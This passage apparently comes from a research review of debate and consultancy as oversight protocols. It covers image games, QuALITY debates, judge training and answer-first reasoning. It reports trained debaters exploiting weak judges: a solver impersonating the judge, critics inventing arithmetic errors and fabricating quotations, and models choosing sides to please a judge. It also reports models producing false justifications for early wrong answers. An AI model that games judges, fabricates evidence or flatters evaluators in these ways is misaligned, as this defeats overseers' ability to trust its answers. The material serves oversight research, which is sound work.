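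The last column suggests that debate's advantage came from B controlling half of the evidence, so that A could no longer count on the rare combination of cells that fooled the judge. At full strength, debate was at most about a point or two better than averaging the judge's opinion over every choice of cells, and on three of the sets it was worse. This is useful, but weaker than the benefit expected in theory, where a judge learns from the exchange something it could not have worked out alone. When the experimenters let each protocol use the strength that suited it best, with A and B equally strong, debate's lead in selection accuracy shrank to less than a point on four sets and under 3 points on the other two. Open consultancy then had the higher judge accuracy on four of the six.

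Averaging works well here because a random part of a picture is usually evidence for the right class. Random lines from a book would rarely contain the answer to a question about its plot, so a weak consultant might do much worse on other tasks.

### When the second player should commit

The experimenters also trained judges on the games themselves. After each game they showed the judge the true class, so it gradually learned how A and B chose their cells. They gave every protocol the same amount of search, 1,296 evaluations by the judge per image, and compared three rules for B:

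- **Pure critic.** B names no answer and tries to lower the judge's score for A's answer.
- **Early rival.** B names an answer as soon as it has heard A's, before the evidence.
- **Late rival.** B names an answer only after the judge has seen all four cells.

A debater that only criticizes never has to offer a better answer, so it can make the judge doubt a good answer without risking anything itself. *my personal research agenda version 1* gives an extreme example from outside the image game, in which B learns to say that whatever A proposes will cause human extinction, and a weak judge agrees every time. If B must name a rival answer, its reward depends on how well that answer scores against A's.

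The early-rival rule has a flaw, however. Suppose the image is a clear 5 and A says so. B will probably lose if it names a 6, but it can tie by also saying 5, because the two answers then have the same score whatever the judge sees. B therefore says 5. The players' choice of cells now has no effect on the result, so they have no reason to reveal the four cells the judge sees rather than any others.

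This happened often in the digit game. The next table shows the two-turn results for trained judges that could see the cells but did not know what A or B had claimed.

| Rule for B | Judge accuracy | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pure critic | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Early rival | 58.4% | 93.8% |
| Late rival | 87.8% | 88.1% |

Under the early-rival rule, the judge did slightly worse than an ordinary judge looking at random cells, which was right 60.6% of the time. A still chose the right digit in almost 94% of games. If A had named a wrong digit, B could have named the right one and won, and this threat was enough to steer A to the right digit even when B ended up agreeing. But the judge learned almost nothing from the evidence, so the debate would have been little help to someone trying to check A's answer.

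Letting B name its digit late gives both players a reason to show good evidence again. Suppose that after four cells the judge gives 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 30%. B's best move is to name 5 and accept a tie. If B's cells had brought 5 down to 40% and 6 up to 45%, B would have named 6 and won. So A has to choose cells that keep 5 the most probable digit, while B has to look for cells that make another digit more probable. Even if both end up naming the same digit, the judge has already seen the evidence.

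With this repair, selection accuracy was almost 6 points lower than under the early-rival rule. The 2018 experiment suggests a possible reason. Under the late-rival rule, A avoids losing only if its digit has the highest score of all ten, which is the same test an honest player faced in 2018 when the liar did not commit. Late naming lets B use whichever digit the evidence favours, which helps when A is wrong but also makes a correct answer harder to defend. The follow-up did not test this explanation. The pure critic did better than the late rival on both measures in this game, so the case for late naming depends on whether letting B criticise without naming a rival causes more trouble in other settings than it did here.

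Forbidding B from giving the same answer as A would also prevent ties. The experimenters rejected this rule because nobody can reliably tell whether two long, free-form answers are really different. The 2018 proposal also avoids such a rule, because the rule would train a system to deceive.

These results support having A commit to an answer at the start and B at the end. People will use A's answer after training, and B needs to know that answer to attack it. B's own answer serves only to make criticism risky for B, which it can do even if B gives it at the end. If B commits at the start, the players may stop producing evidence when they agree, even if both are wrong.

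### A judge that knows what the first player claimed

Debate lost most of its advantage when the judges were trained. When trained judges could not see A's claim, they were right on 95.8% of the digits in open consultancy, a higher share than in any form of debate. Trained judges have learned which combinations of cells are misleading, so a consultant cannot exploit those combinations as easily.

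The experimenters then let the judge see A's claim, as a judge would in any realistic use, and B's claim if B had made one. The table shows selection accuracy for two-turn debates on two of the image sets.

| Protocol | Digits | Clothing, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, pure critic | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| Debate, early rival | 94.0% | 76.2% |
| Debate, late rival | 94.1% | 75.5% |

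Debate's largest lead was less than one point. Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates, by about 5 points on the digits and 8 to 10 on the altered clothing, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. Debate was also about a point ahead of open consultancy in a smaller test on the photographs, but the experimenters estimated that this difference was not statistically significant.

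Judge accuracy matched selection accuracy almost exactly in every condition because the judge had learned to adopt A's answer nearly every time. Roger had warned that a judge who accepts every answer leaves the system nothing to learn from. The judges in this game avoided that problem because they could still give a claim a lower score when the cells contradicted it. Naming the true class usually earned A the highest score, so the judge was usually right to believe A. Some false claims still scored higher than the truth, and A made them because its only objective was a high score. On the altered clothing images, A committed to a wrong class about a quarter of the time, although a network that saw the whole image was right on 97% of them.

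With this kind of judge, an early claim is itself strong evidence. Under the early-rival rule, the judge's accuracy rose from 58% to 94% once it could see the claims, but it could reach 94% by copying A, even if the cells were no more informative than before. An experimenter who looked only at judge accuracy would therefore miss the flaw in the rule.

The follow-up also checked whether the judges were using the debate. For each debate judge, the experimenters trained another that saw the same kind of evidence but did not know which player had revealed which cell. When the claim was hidden, the judges that knew this scored about 5 points higher in two-turn debates with a pure critic and about 11 points higher in four-turn debates. When the claim was visible, the difference was at most about 1 point on the digits and 2.4 points on the altered clothing, and sometimes the judges that did not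 know did better. The judges that could not see the claim may have used the players' identities mainly to work out which digit A was arguing for. The judges that knew who had revealed each cell also had a different network design from those that did not, so the comparison is not exact.

The results depend heavily on what the judge learns to do. In a version that failed, the experimenters trained some judges only to say whether A's claim was correct, instead of naming the class themselves. A's selection accuracy fell to about 10% for ten of the thirteen judges, which is no better than picking a class at random, even though the judges' own predictions kept improving during training. This can happen if the judge learns to call every claim false. The judge is then right nine times out of ten when A picks at random, and A has no reason to pick anything better. A committed to its answer in these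 games too, but this didn't help because A was rewarded no more for a true answer than for a false one.

All the trained judges learned from the true answers. This makes them useful for studying how a well-prepared judge would behave, but it brings back the problem that led Irving and colleagues to keep their judge fixed. Questions that nobody can answer provide no true answers to train on, so developers would have to train the judge on other questions and hope its skill carries over.

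### Adding a message to the evidence

The experimenters also tried a very small substitute for language, letting players send the judge a single 0 or 1, with no fixed meaning, along with each cell. If these signals had helped, the players would have been passing on some of their own analysis, as a debater does by explaining evidence. The players used the signals and the judge responded to them, but its accuracy hardly changed. On the altered clothing images, two-turn debate had a selection accuracy of 72.0% with the signals and 71.6% without them. The signals mostly repeated A's claim, which the judge could already see.

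Image games may be a poor test of the benefits of argument because their judge sees only four cells and so lacks evidence, whereas the judge in the theory of debate lacks computing power. An explanation can reduce the computation that a judge must do, but it cannot replace a missing part of a picture. The experimenters suggest that debate may help more on tasks where the judge has all the evidence but cannot process it.

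## Experiments with language models that are assigned an answer or choose one

In the first debate experiments in ordinary language, as in the image games, the judge lacked evidence. Judges answered multiple-choice questions about long stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. They could not read the stories, but the debaters could read and quote from them. The experimenters told each debater which answer to defend, so the debaters could not choose an answer or change it later.

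### Assigned answers and hidden stories

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters and longer exchanges, and their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy. Many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant passage, which an opponent could have quoted. Debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

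In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models by making them more persuasive, for example by having a debater write several arguments and keeping the best one. The table shows how often judges were right with the most persuasive models.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
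| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, the same gap as in 2023. For model judges the gap was 22 points, mainly because consultancy hardly helped them. Julian Michael, the 2023 study's lead author, said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the model judge was far too easy to exploit and believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant's answer is right half the time, a judge that accepts 90% of answers is between 40% and 60% accurate, whichever answers it rejects.

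Debate does not make every model a more accurate judge. In one setting of the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

### Why a consultant that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline

When answers are assigned, one speaker in a debate always defends the right answer, whereas the lone speaker in a consultancy defends the wrong one half the time. Debate may therefore outperform consultancy because the judge always hears the case for the right answer, even if the debaters' replies to each other add nothing. Double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer, removes this difference. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, notes that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in the one debate-training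 study that included it.

Random assignment also removes the information in the consultant's choice of answer. A judge who accepts nearly every answer is right about half the time under random assignment, but does well when the consultant chooses its own answer and usually chooses correctly.

Developers train most models to be honest, which may make them poor at defending falsehoods. A team at New York University planned to have people with no programming experience judge debates about what a piece of code would output. The team gave up the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. A system that had learned to win by any means might lie much better, so experiments with these models could make a protocol look safer than it is.

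### Nine tasks, and a choice reconstructed afterwards

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images.

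With assigned answers, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all types of task. Debate compared less favorably with having the judge answer alone. Most judges who could not read the text did better with debate than without it, but judges who read the text themselves did better still. When nothing was hidden from the judges, the two of intermediate ability gained little or nothing from debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with it than without it. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

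Kenton and colleagues reused these transcripts to study chosen answers. They asked the debating model each question directly and treated its reply as its choice. For open consultancy, they kept only the transcripts in which the consultant had been told to defend that answer. For open debate, they called the debater defending that answer the *protagonist*. The model's choice was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images.

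In open consultancy, judges followed the model's choice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices and somewhat more of the right ones. Because the model chose correctly far more often than not, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on the hidden-text questions. On the other questions, the weaker judges were also more accurate in open consultancy, while the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both.

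The first version of the study contained an error that made open consultancy look worse. Roger pointed out that the weak judges in open consultancy would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant. The team then checked its code, and a member reported that they had filtered the transcripts by the weak judge's answer instead of the consultant's. The correction raised judge accuracy in open consultancy above that in open debate, to roughly the consultant's accuracy when answering alone. In the final version, which filters by the consultant's answer, judges still catch more wrong choices in debate.

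Filtering cannot show how choosing an answer affects the argument that follows, because every speaker was instructed to defend one side. Judge accuracy was also bound to be almost the same in open debate as in ordinary debate, since both figures come from nearly the same transcripts. The model made its choice by answering the question with no judge to persuade, so a system rewarded for winning might have chosen differently.

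The filter also changes which questions the judge sees. Judges were worse at rejecting a wrong answer when the consultant had "chosen" it than when the experimenters had assigned it at random. Developers most need the judge's help on questions the strong model gets wrong, but Kenton and colleagues suspect that these questions are harder than average, which makes the judge less likely to notice the mistake.

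### Debaters that write their own answers

In a February 2026 study, Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own answers. The debaters wrote solutions to programming tasks and abstract grid puzzles, so both could be right or both wrong, and the judge could accept or reject both. The study used two pairs of small models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Debate led to worse verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equal ones in 4 and better ones in 1.

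Debate did the most harm when both debaters were wrong. In programming debates between two copies of GPT-5 mini, the judge gave the right verdict in only 11% of these cases, compared with 62% when each copy argued for its solution separately.

| What the judge saw | Wrong solutions approved |
|---|---|
| Two solutions with no arguments | 30% |
| Two solutions, each with a separate defence | 39% |
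| Two solutions and a debate | 90% |

Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. In every earlier experiment with two assigned answers, one of the two was true, so that conclusion would have been correct and the experiments could not reveal this weakness. The debates changed 21% of the verdicts the judge had given from the solutions alone, and about three-quarters of those changes were for the worse.

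In nearly every condition, the judges did at least as well when they saw only the solutions as when they also read the arguments. Seeing a stronger model's answer helped them, but the advocacy added no measurable benefit. Debate came out ahead only on the grid puzzles, when debaters wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the best. The judge's accuracy was then 80.1% with debate and 75.0% with consultancy.

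Three months later, Elasky and colleagues reported better results with a different arrangement, where a critic decides whether to agree with a single proposed solution. Debate significantly raised the judge's score for labelling solutions in three of five pairings of a debater with a judge. The gains were 14 and 16 points in two of these pairings. In the third, the gain was 14 points with one prompt for the judge and 7 with a simpler one. In all three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right solutions as before.

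In the other two pairings, debate had no effect. Elasky and colleagues found that where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but in only 16–31% when there was a critic. Five pairings are too few to separate these two conditions from general differences in ability.

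Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairings where debate helped, removing all later speeches left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged, so the rule that neither side could switch during the round can have had little effect on the judge. Debate helped because the proposer had produced a definite solution and the critic had examined it independently.

A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about this study, objected that a critic that is allowed to agree is closer to an assistant grader than to an adversary. The researchers agreed that their format is not adversarial. Their critic had no reward for winning, so its honest agreement shows how a helpful model behaves when asked to check an answer, but not how a critic would behave after training on the judge's verdicts.

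### Choosing a side to please the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that is free to choose its side defends what it believes or what it expects the judge to like. They first asked four models for a position on 300 contested questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They repeated and reworded each question and kept the 145 on which all four models stayed consistent.

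They then told each model that it had to persuade a judge, described the judge as someone whose character clashed with the model's earlier position, and asked the model to choose a side to defend. In one example, a model had put doing one's duty above retribution, so the researchers described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models rarely abandoned their earlier position without such a description, but did so far more often after reading one.

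Expecting an opponent did not reliably discourage models from switching to the side the judge seemed to favour. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often before a consultancy than before a debate, while GPT-4o and o3 did the opposite. Debaters were instructed not to concede or change sides once the argument started, so a model had to keep defending its position, even one it had picked only because the judge seemed to favour it.

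The described judge was fictional. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided every case, with instructions to be objective and no assigned character. The models persuaded Haiku more often when they defended their earlier position than when they opposed it, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues say this supports the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that debaters defending their own beliefs were often defending the judge's beliefs too. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing, in 78% of consultancies and about 85% of debates on average, so its own opinions seem to have strongly influenced its decisions. Most models would also give the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. Carro and colleagues describe their way of measuring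 beliefs as relatively weak.

Another model, GPT-5, also compared arguments without knowing which ones matched their writer's beliefs. It generally preferred the arguments that went against those beliefs, and rated them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. Perhaps a position that is hard to defend needs a more elaborate defence. Whatever the reason, a judge who looks for polished argument could favour a side that the speaker does not believe.

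Knowing who the judge is does not have to be harmful when an opponent must argue the other side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had models debate claims about COVID-19 and the climate before judges with mainstream or sceptical views. Language models playing these judges were most accurate, at 78.5%, when the debaters knew whom they were addressing. Each side of the claim still had a defender, so the debaters could use what they knew about the judge to adapt their arguments but not to choose a side.

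### Training on the judge's verdicts

Most of these experiments prompted models to argue without training them further. To learn which answers a model comes to prefer when it is rewarded for winning, researchers have to train it. The early training studies could not show this because they assigned the answers. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan described one such study at Anthropic, in which debaters improved by playing against copies of themselves. The judge was trained extensively on questions whose answers the experimenters knew.

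*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a Llama model to debate QuALITY questions. The judge was trained to give calibrated probabilities so that it would not automatically believe a consultant. Debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, but accuracy did not rise significantly as consultants grew stronger. Because the debaters defended the wrong answer half the time, the study measured whether training to win debates helps the judge and did not measure selection accuracy.

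In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues studied selection accuracy by having a model write many proposals and critiques and keeping the ones that won, to approximate training with less compute. Adding a critic made the winning proposals more accurate, but selecting for critics that won more often improved accuracy only slightly more.

In their 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained models in full and let the solver choose its own answer. Their baseline, in which a solver presents a solution to a judge without any critic, closely resembles open consultancy. If Roger's argument is right, such a solver should learn to give true answers as long as they are easier to defend. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, but fell once the solver learned to impersonate the judge. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000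 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. Avoiding a collapse after the peak is the greater benefit, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and would not know when to stop training.

The solver committed to an answer in both versions, so commitment alone did not stop it from exploiting the judge, but adding an opponent did. Even then, the experimenters had to limit the critic's length, because in early trials without a limit it wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, whether the solver's answer was right or wrong. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect that without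 a restriction like this, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge. They cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and saw the solver's accuracy rise while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

In one test of assigned answers, they instructed the solver to give a wrong final answer and then trained it on the judge's verdicts as usual. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a solver without the instruction. Convincing the judge was evidently easier with a correct solution than with a wrong one. This supports Roger's claim that a reward for convincing the judge can override what a system was told to do, although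 an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than an aim the system acquired in earlier training.

With a deliberately weakened judge, the solver's accuracy improved about as much with a critic instructed to mislead as with an ordinary critic, even though the misleading critic invented arithmetic errors and often fooled the judge. The ordinary critic also fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question when the judge was weakened. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, but the solver started using capital letters and making accusations in its replies.

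The critic earned reward only by defeating the solver, so it had little reason to concede. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, which might have made it more willing to concede, but the results were no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse. They also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, using the answer key. A critic willing to admit the truth is of limited use if the judge doesn't respond to it, and this one improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it gave the verdict itself.

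### Freedom to change sides

None of these experiments varied when the answer became final, because assigned and chosen answers were both fixed before the judge heard an argument. Nobody appears to have used language models to repeat the comparison from the 2018 digit game, keeping the same debaters, judge and questions and changing only when the debater commits to an answer.

Researchers have paid slightly more attention to whether a model may *withdraw* its answer. In the closest test, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer after each exchange.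 Judges were right 49.2% of the time after debate and 62.1% after cooperation.

The models' goal changed along with their freedom to switch answers, and a third condition suggests that the goal matters. In double consultancy, neither model saw the other's case, so nothing prompted either to switch. Judges were right 57.0% of the time, almost eight percentage points more than after a debate in which the answers were equally fixed, so fixed answers alone do not explain why debate did so badly.

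The cooperating models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues checked. The method is therefore only as good as the models' decisions to switch answers. The frequencies that the paper reports for each kind of move imply the following rates.

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
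| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o abandoned its answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. Only Kimi K2 Thinking was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Its pairing with GLM-4.6 produced most of the gain over debate, averaging 21 points, compared with 4 for the pairing of GPT-4o and Claude. On the hardest questions, judges were right 38% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude cooperated and 57% after they argued separately.

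A judge who always trusted the stronger model in each pair would have been right on 64.6% of the questions, slightly more than with cooperation. However, a real judge may not know which model is stronger. Cooperation also helped only weak judges. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, more capable judges did about 3 or 4 points better with debate, perhaps because they could follow the conflict between the arguments.

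Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest. In their protocol, a model could switch only to its partner's answer, so a dishonest model could not have switched in the way the 2018 rule was meant to stop.

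## Experiments on what an early answer does to a language model's own reasoning

An early answer can also affect the model that gives it, even without an opponent or judge. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own words. Training teaches models to write continuations that fit what came before, and if a response opens with "No", an argument for yes would not fit.

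Answering before reasoning can do two kinds of harm. The model may be wrong more often because it hasn't done the work first. Its explanation may also hide where the answer came from, even when the answer is right. Restoring the lost accuracy does not necessarily make the explanation more honest.

### False answers that produce false reasons

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed twelve flights and asked whether they connected two cities. Answering these questions takes several steps, and a model can do only limited computation per token, so an immediate yes or no is close to a guess.

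Both models usually answered immediately anyway. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 was right on 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.87%.

The models gave a justification for every wrong answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues showed each model its own false claims in new conversations, and ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. The models therefore made most of these claims to support the first word of their response, not because they didn't know better.

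The low accuracy is weak evidence about the models' general ability, because every question in a set had the same right answer. All the numbers were prime, for example, so a model that leaned towards "not prime" failed almost every time. A habit of saying no could also inflate the recognition figures, since no was the right answer when a model was asked whether its false claim was true. But on the senator and flight questions, the models had to change from a wrong yes to a right no, and a fixed habit of saying no would not explain that change.

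Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of the remaining wrong responses contained a claim that the model could identify as false. An early mistake in the reasoning had the same effect as an early answer. In one response, ChatGPT said there were three flights out of a city that had two, then named a third that did not exist.

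### Whether errors compound more in larger models

In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti studied how errors spread through long factual answers from 11 Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 models. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A Claude model with web search checked each claim. The table gives results for three of the Qwen3 models on open-ended factual questions.

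| Model size | Claims with support | Error rate at the start of a response | Relative increase by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% |
| 8 billion | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% |
| 32 billion | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% |

Larger models made fewer errors overall, although the title suggests that they are less reliable. Applying each model's increase to its starting error rate gives a final rate of roughly 72% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest. The larger model starts with a much lower error rate but loses more of its advantage as it writes.

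Chakrabarti also compared how often a model's next claim was wrong after an error and after a correct claim. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the next claim was wrong 74% of the time after a correct claim and about 80% of the time after an error, an increase by a factor of 1.08. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29% and about 50%, an increase by a factor of 1.71.

Errors might cluster like this because some topics are harder. To limit that effect, Chakrabarti kept only responses that mixed correct and incorrect claims, and the pattern remained. The control is imperfect because one half of a biography can be well documented and the other half obscure.

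An intervention gives better evidence that one error causes the next. A stronger model processed the response as a smaller model wrote it. Where the two diverged, the intervention made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while holding their average disagreement constant. With the best setting for each of six models, later errors fell by 35–74%. Applying the change only between two consecutive errors prevented 21–60% of the second errors. However, the intervention also used the stronger model's information about which tokens were suspect, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from stopping one error from causing another.

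These models were writing a series of facts with private reasoning switched off, and none had to state a conclusion and defend it. The study therefore supports the general mechanism behind the 2023 result, but it does not measure how much harm answering first does.

*Self-conditioning* is a related effect, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this effect in long chains of very simple steps. Telling the model to check its work did not fully remove it. Hiding all but the most recent steps helped considerably, but this is possible only when later steps don't depend on much earlier ones.

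### Sticking to an answer that is in view

An experimenter can delete a language model's first answer from the text before asking it again, whereas psychologists cannot make people forget what they said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used this to test whether models stick to their answers. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. They showed the model its first answer half the time and replaced it with "xx" otherwise.

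Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden, even though seeing that answer gave the model no new information about the city. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the model could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed its answer.

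In a separate test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. When shown this obviously wrong answer, the model switched 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. It was therefore still reading the question rather than simply copying the answer it was shown.

Kumaran and colleagues also calculated how confident the model should have been in its first answer, given its initial confidence and the accuracy of the advice. The table shows how many percentage points its actual confidence was above or below that level.

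| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Seeing its own answer made the model overconfident when nobody challenged it. But when an adviser disagreed, the model overreacted badly if it could not see its answer. Even when told that the adviser was right only half the time, which makes the advice worthless, it switched in about half the cases where it had been 77% confident. Seeing its answer counteracted this overreaction and brought the model's confidence closer to the right level.

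A rule against changing answers during a debate could therefore help a model that changes its answer too easily when challenged, but it does harm when the objection is sound. GPT-4o is an obvious candidate for such a rule, because it abandoned right and wrong answers equally often when Jiang and colleagues let it cooperate.

### Answering before or after the explanation

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to give either the answer or the reasoning first on three sets of mostly mathematical problems. When Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, had to answer first, its accuracy fell by as much as 67%, and it got only about 23% of the grade-school mathematics problems right.

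They compared it with LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blank positions and fills in the ones it is most confident about, wherever they are. LLaDA's accuracy fell by at most 14%. It filled in the answer to an easy sum after about 10 of 256 steps, but the answer to the hardest formula only at about step 203, even though the answer came first in the text.

The reader of such a response sees the answer first, but the model produced much of the reasoning before it. The loss of accuracy comes from the model answering before it reasons, and a protocol can have the model reason first while still showing the judge the answer first. An ordinary model can do the same by reasoning privately and then publishing its answer followed by its argument.

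LLaDA and Qwen differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test within single diffusion models. The researchers reserved one position for the answer to a multiple-choice mathematics question and prevented the model from filling it until about halfway through generation. As a control, they delayed one reasoning token that the model would otherwise have filled at nearly the same time as the answer. The table gives accuracy on 640 questions.

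| Model | No delay | One reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a piece of reasoning did, but only by about two points for the two LLaDA models. Yeom and colleagues note that a reserved slot makes models settle on their answers much earlier than in ordinary writing, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

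Answering early lowers accuracy more when a question needs more reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved about 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning, but 10% when it had to submit the answer through a software interface, where it left out the reasoning altogether. On fact-checking, it made little difference whether the verdict or the justification came first. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was right 69.7% of the time with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first, while Qwen3-8B was right 89.5% and 88.0% of the time, respectively.

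Most people who ask a model for an explanation don't specify whether it should come before or after the answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that simply asking for an explanation raised the accuracy of 38 models on graduate economics questions from 49% to 56%. Models can also commit to a solution before their final answer without being asked to. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that some models started logic puzzles by filling in a table of the solution before working through the clues, then carried the mistakes into later steps. A format with a separate field for reasoning prevented this.

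On matters of opinion, requiring a model to explain before it answers can change the answer without making it more or less accurate. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models about support for affordable housing. When the models had to explain before choosing, their choices matched their direct answers 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7% of the time. A developer trying to find out a model's opinion on such a question therefore gets an answer that depends on the format.

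### Answers that exist before the written reasoning

A model that has to reason before answering may still not base its answer on that reasoning. Researchers can test this by training a small program, called a *probe*, to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applied probes to five small models just before they began to reason about yes-or-no questions. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Every score was at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

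The experimenters also replaced the written reasoning with dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the model changed its answer at most 20% of the time, so it rarely needed the text. But when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms. A model can therefore have an answer before it reasons and still give it up when the text supports a different one, so it is less bound by its early answer than a debater is by a committed position.

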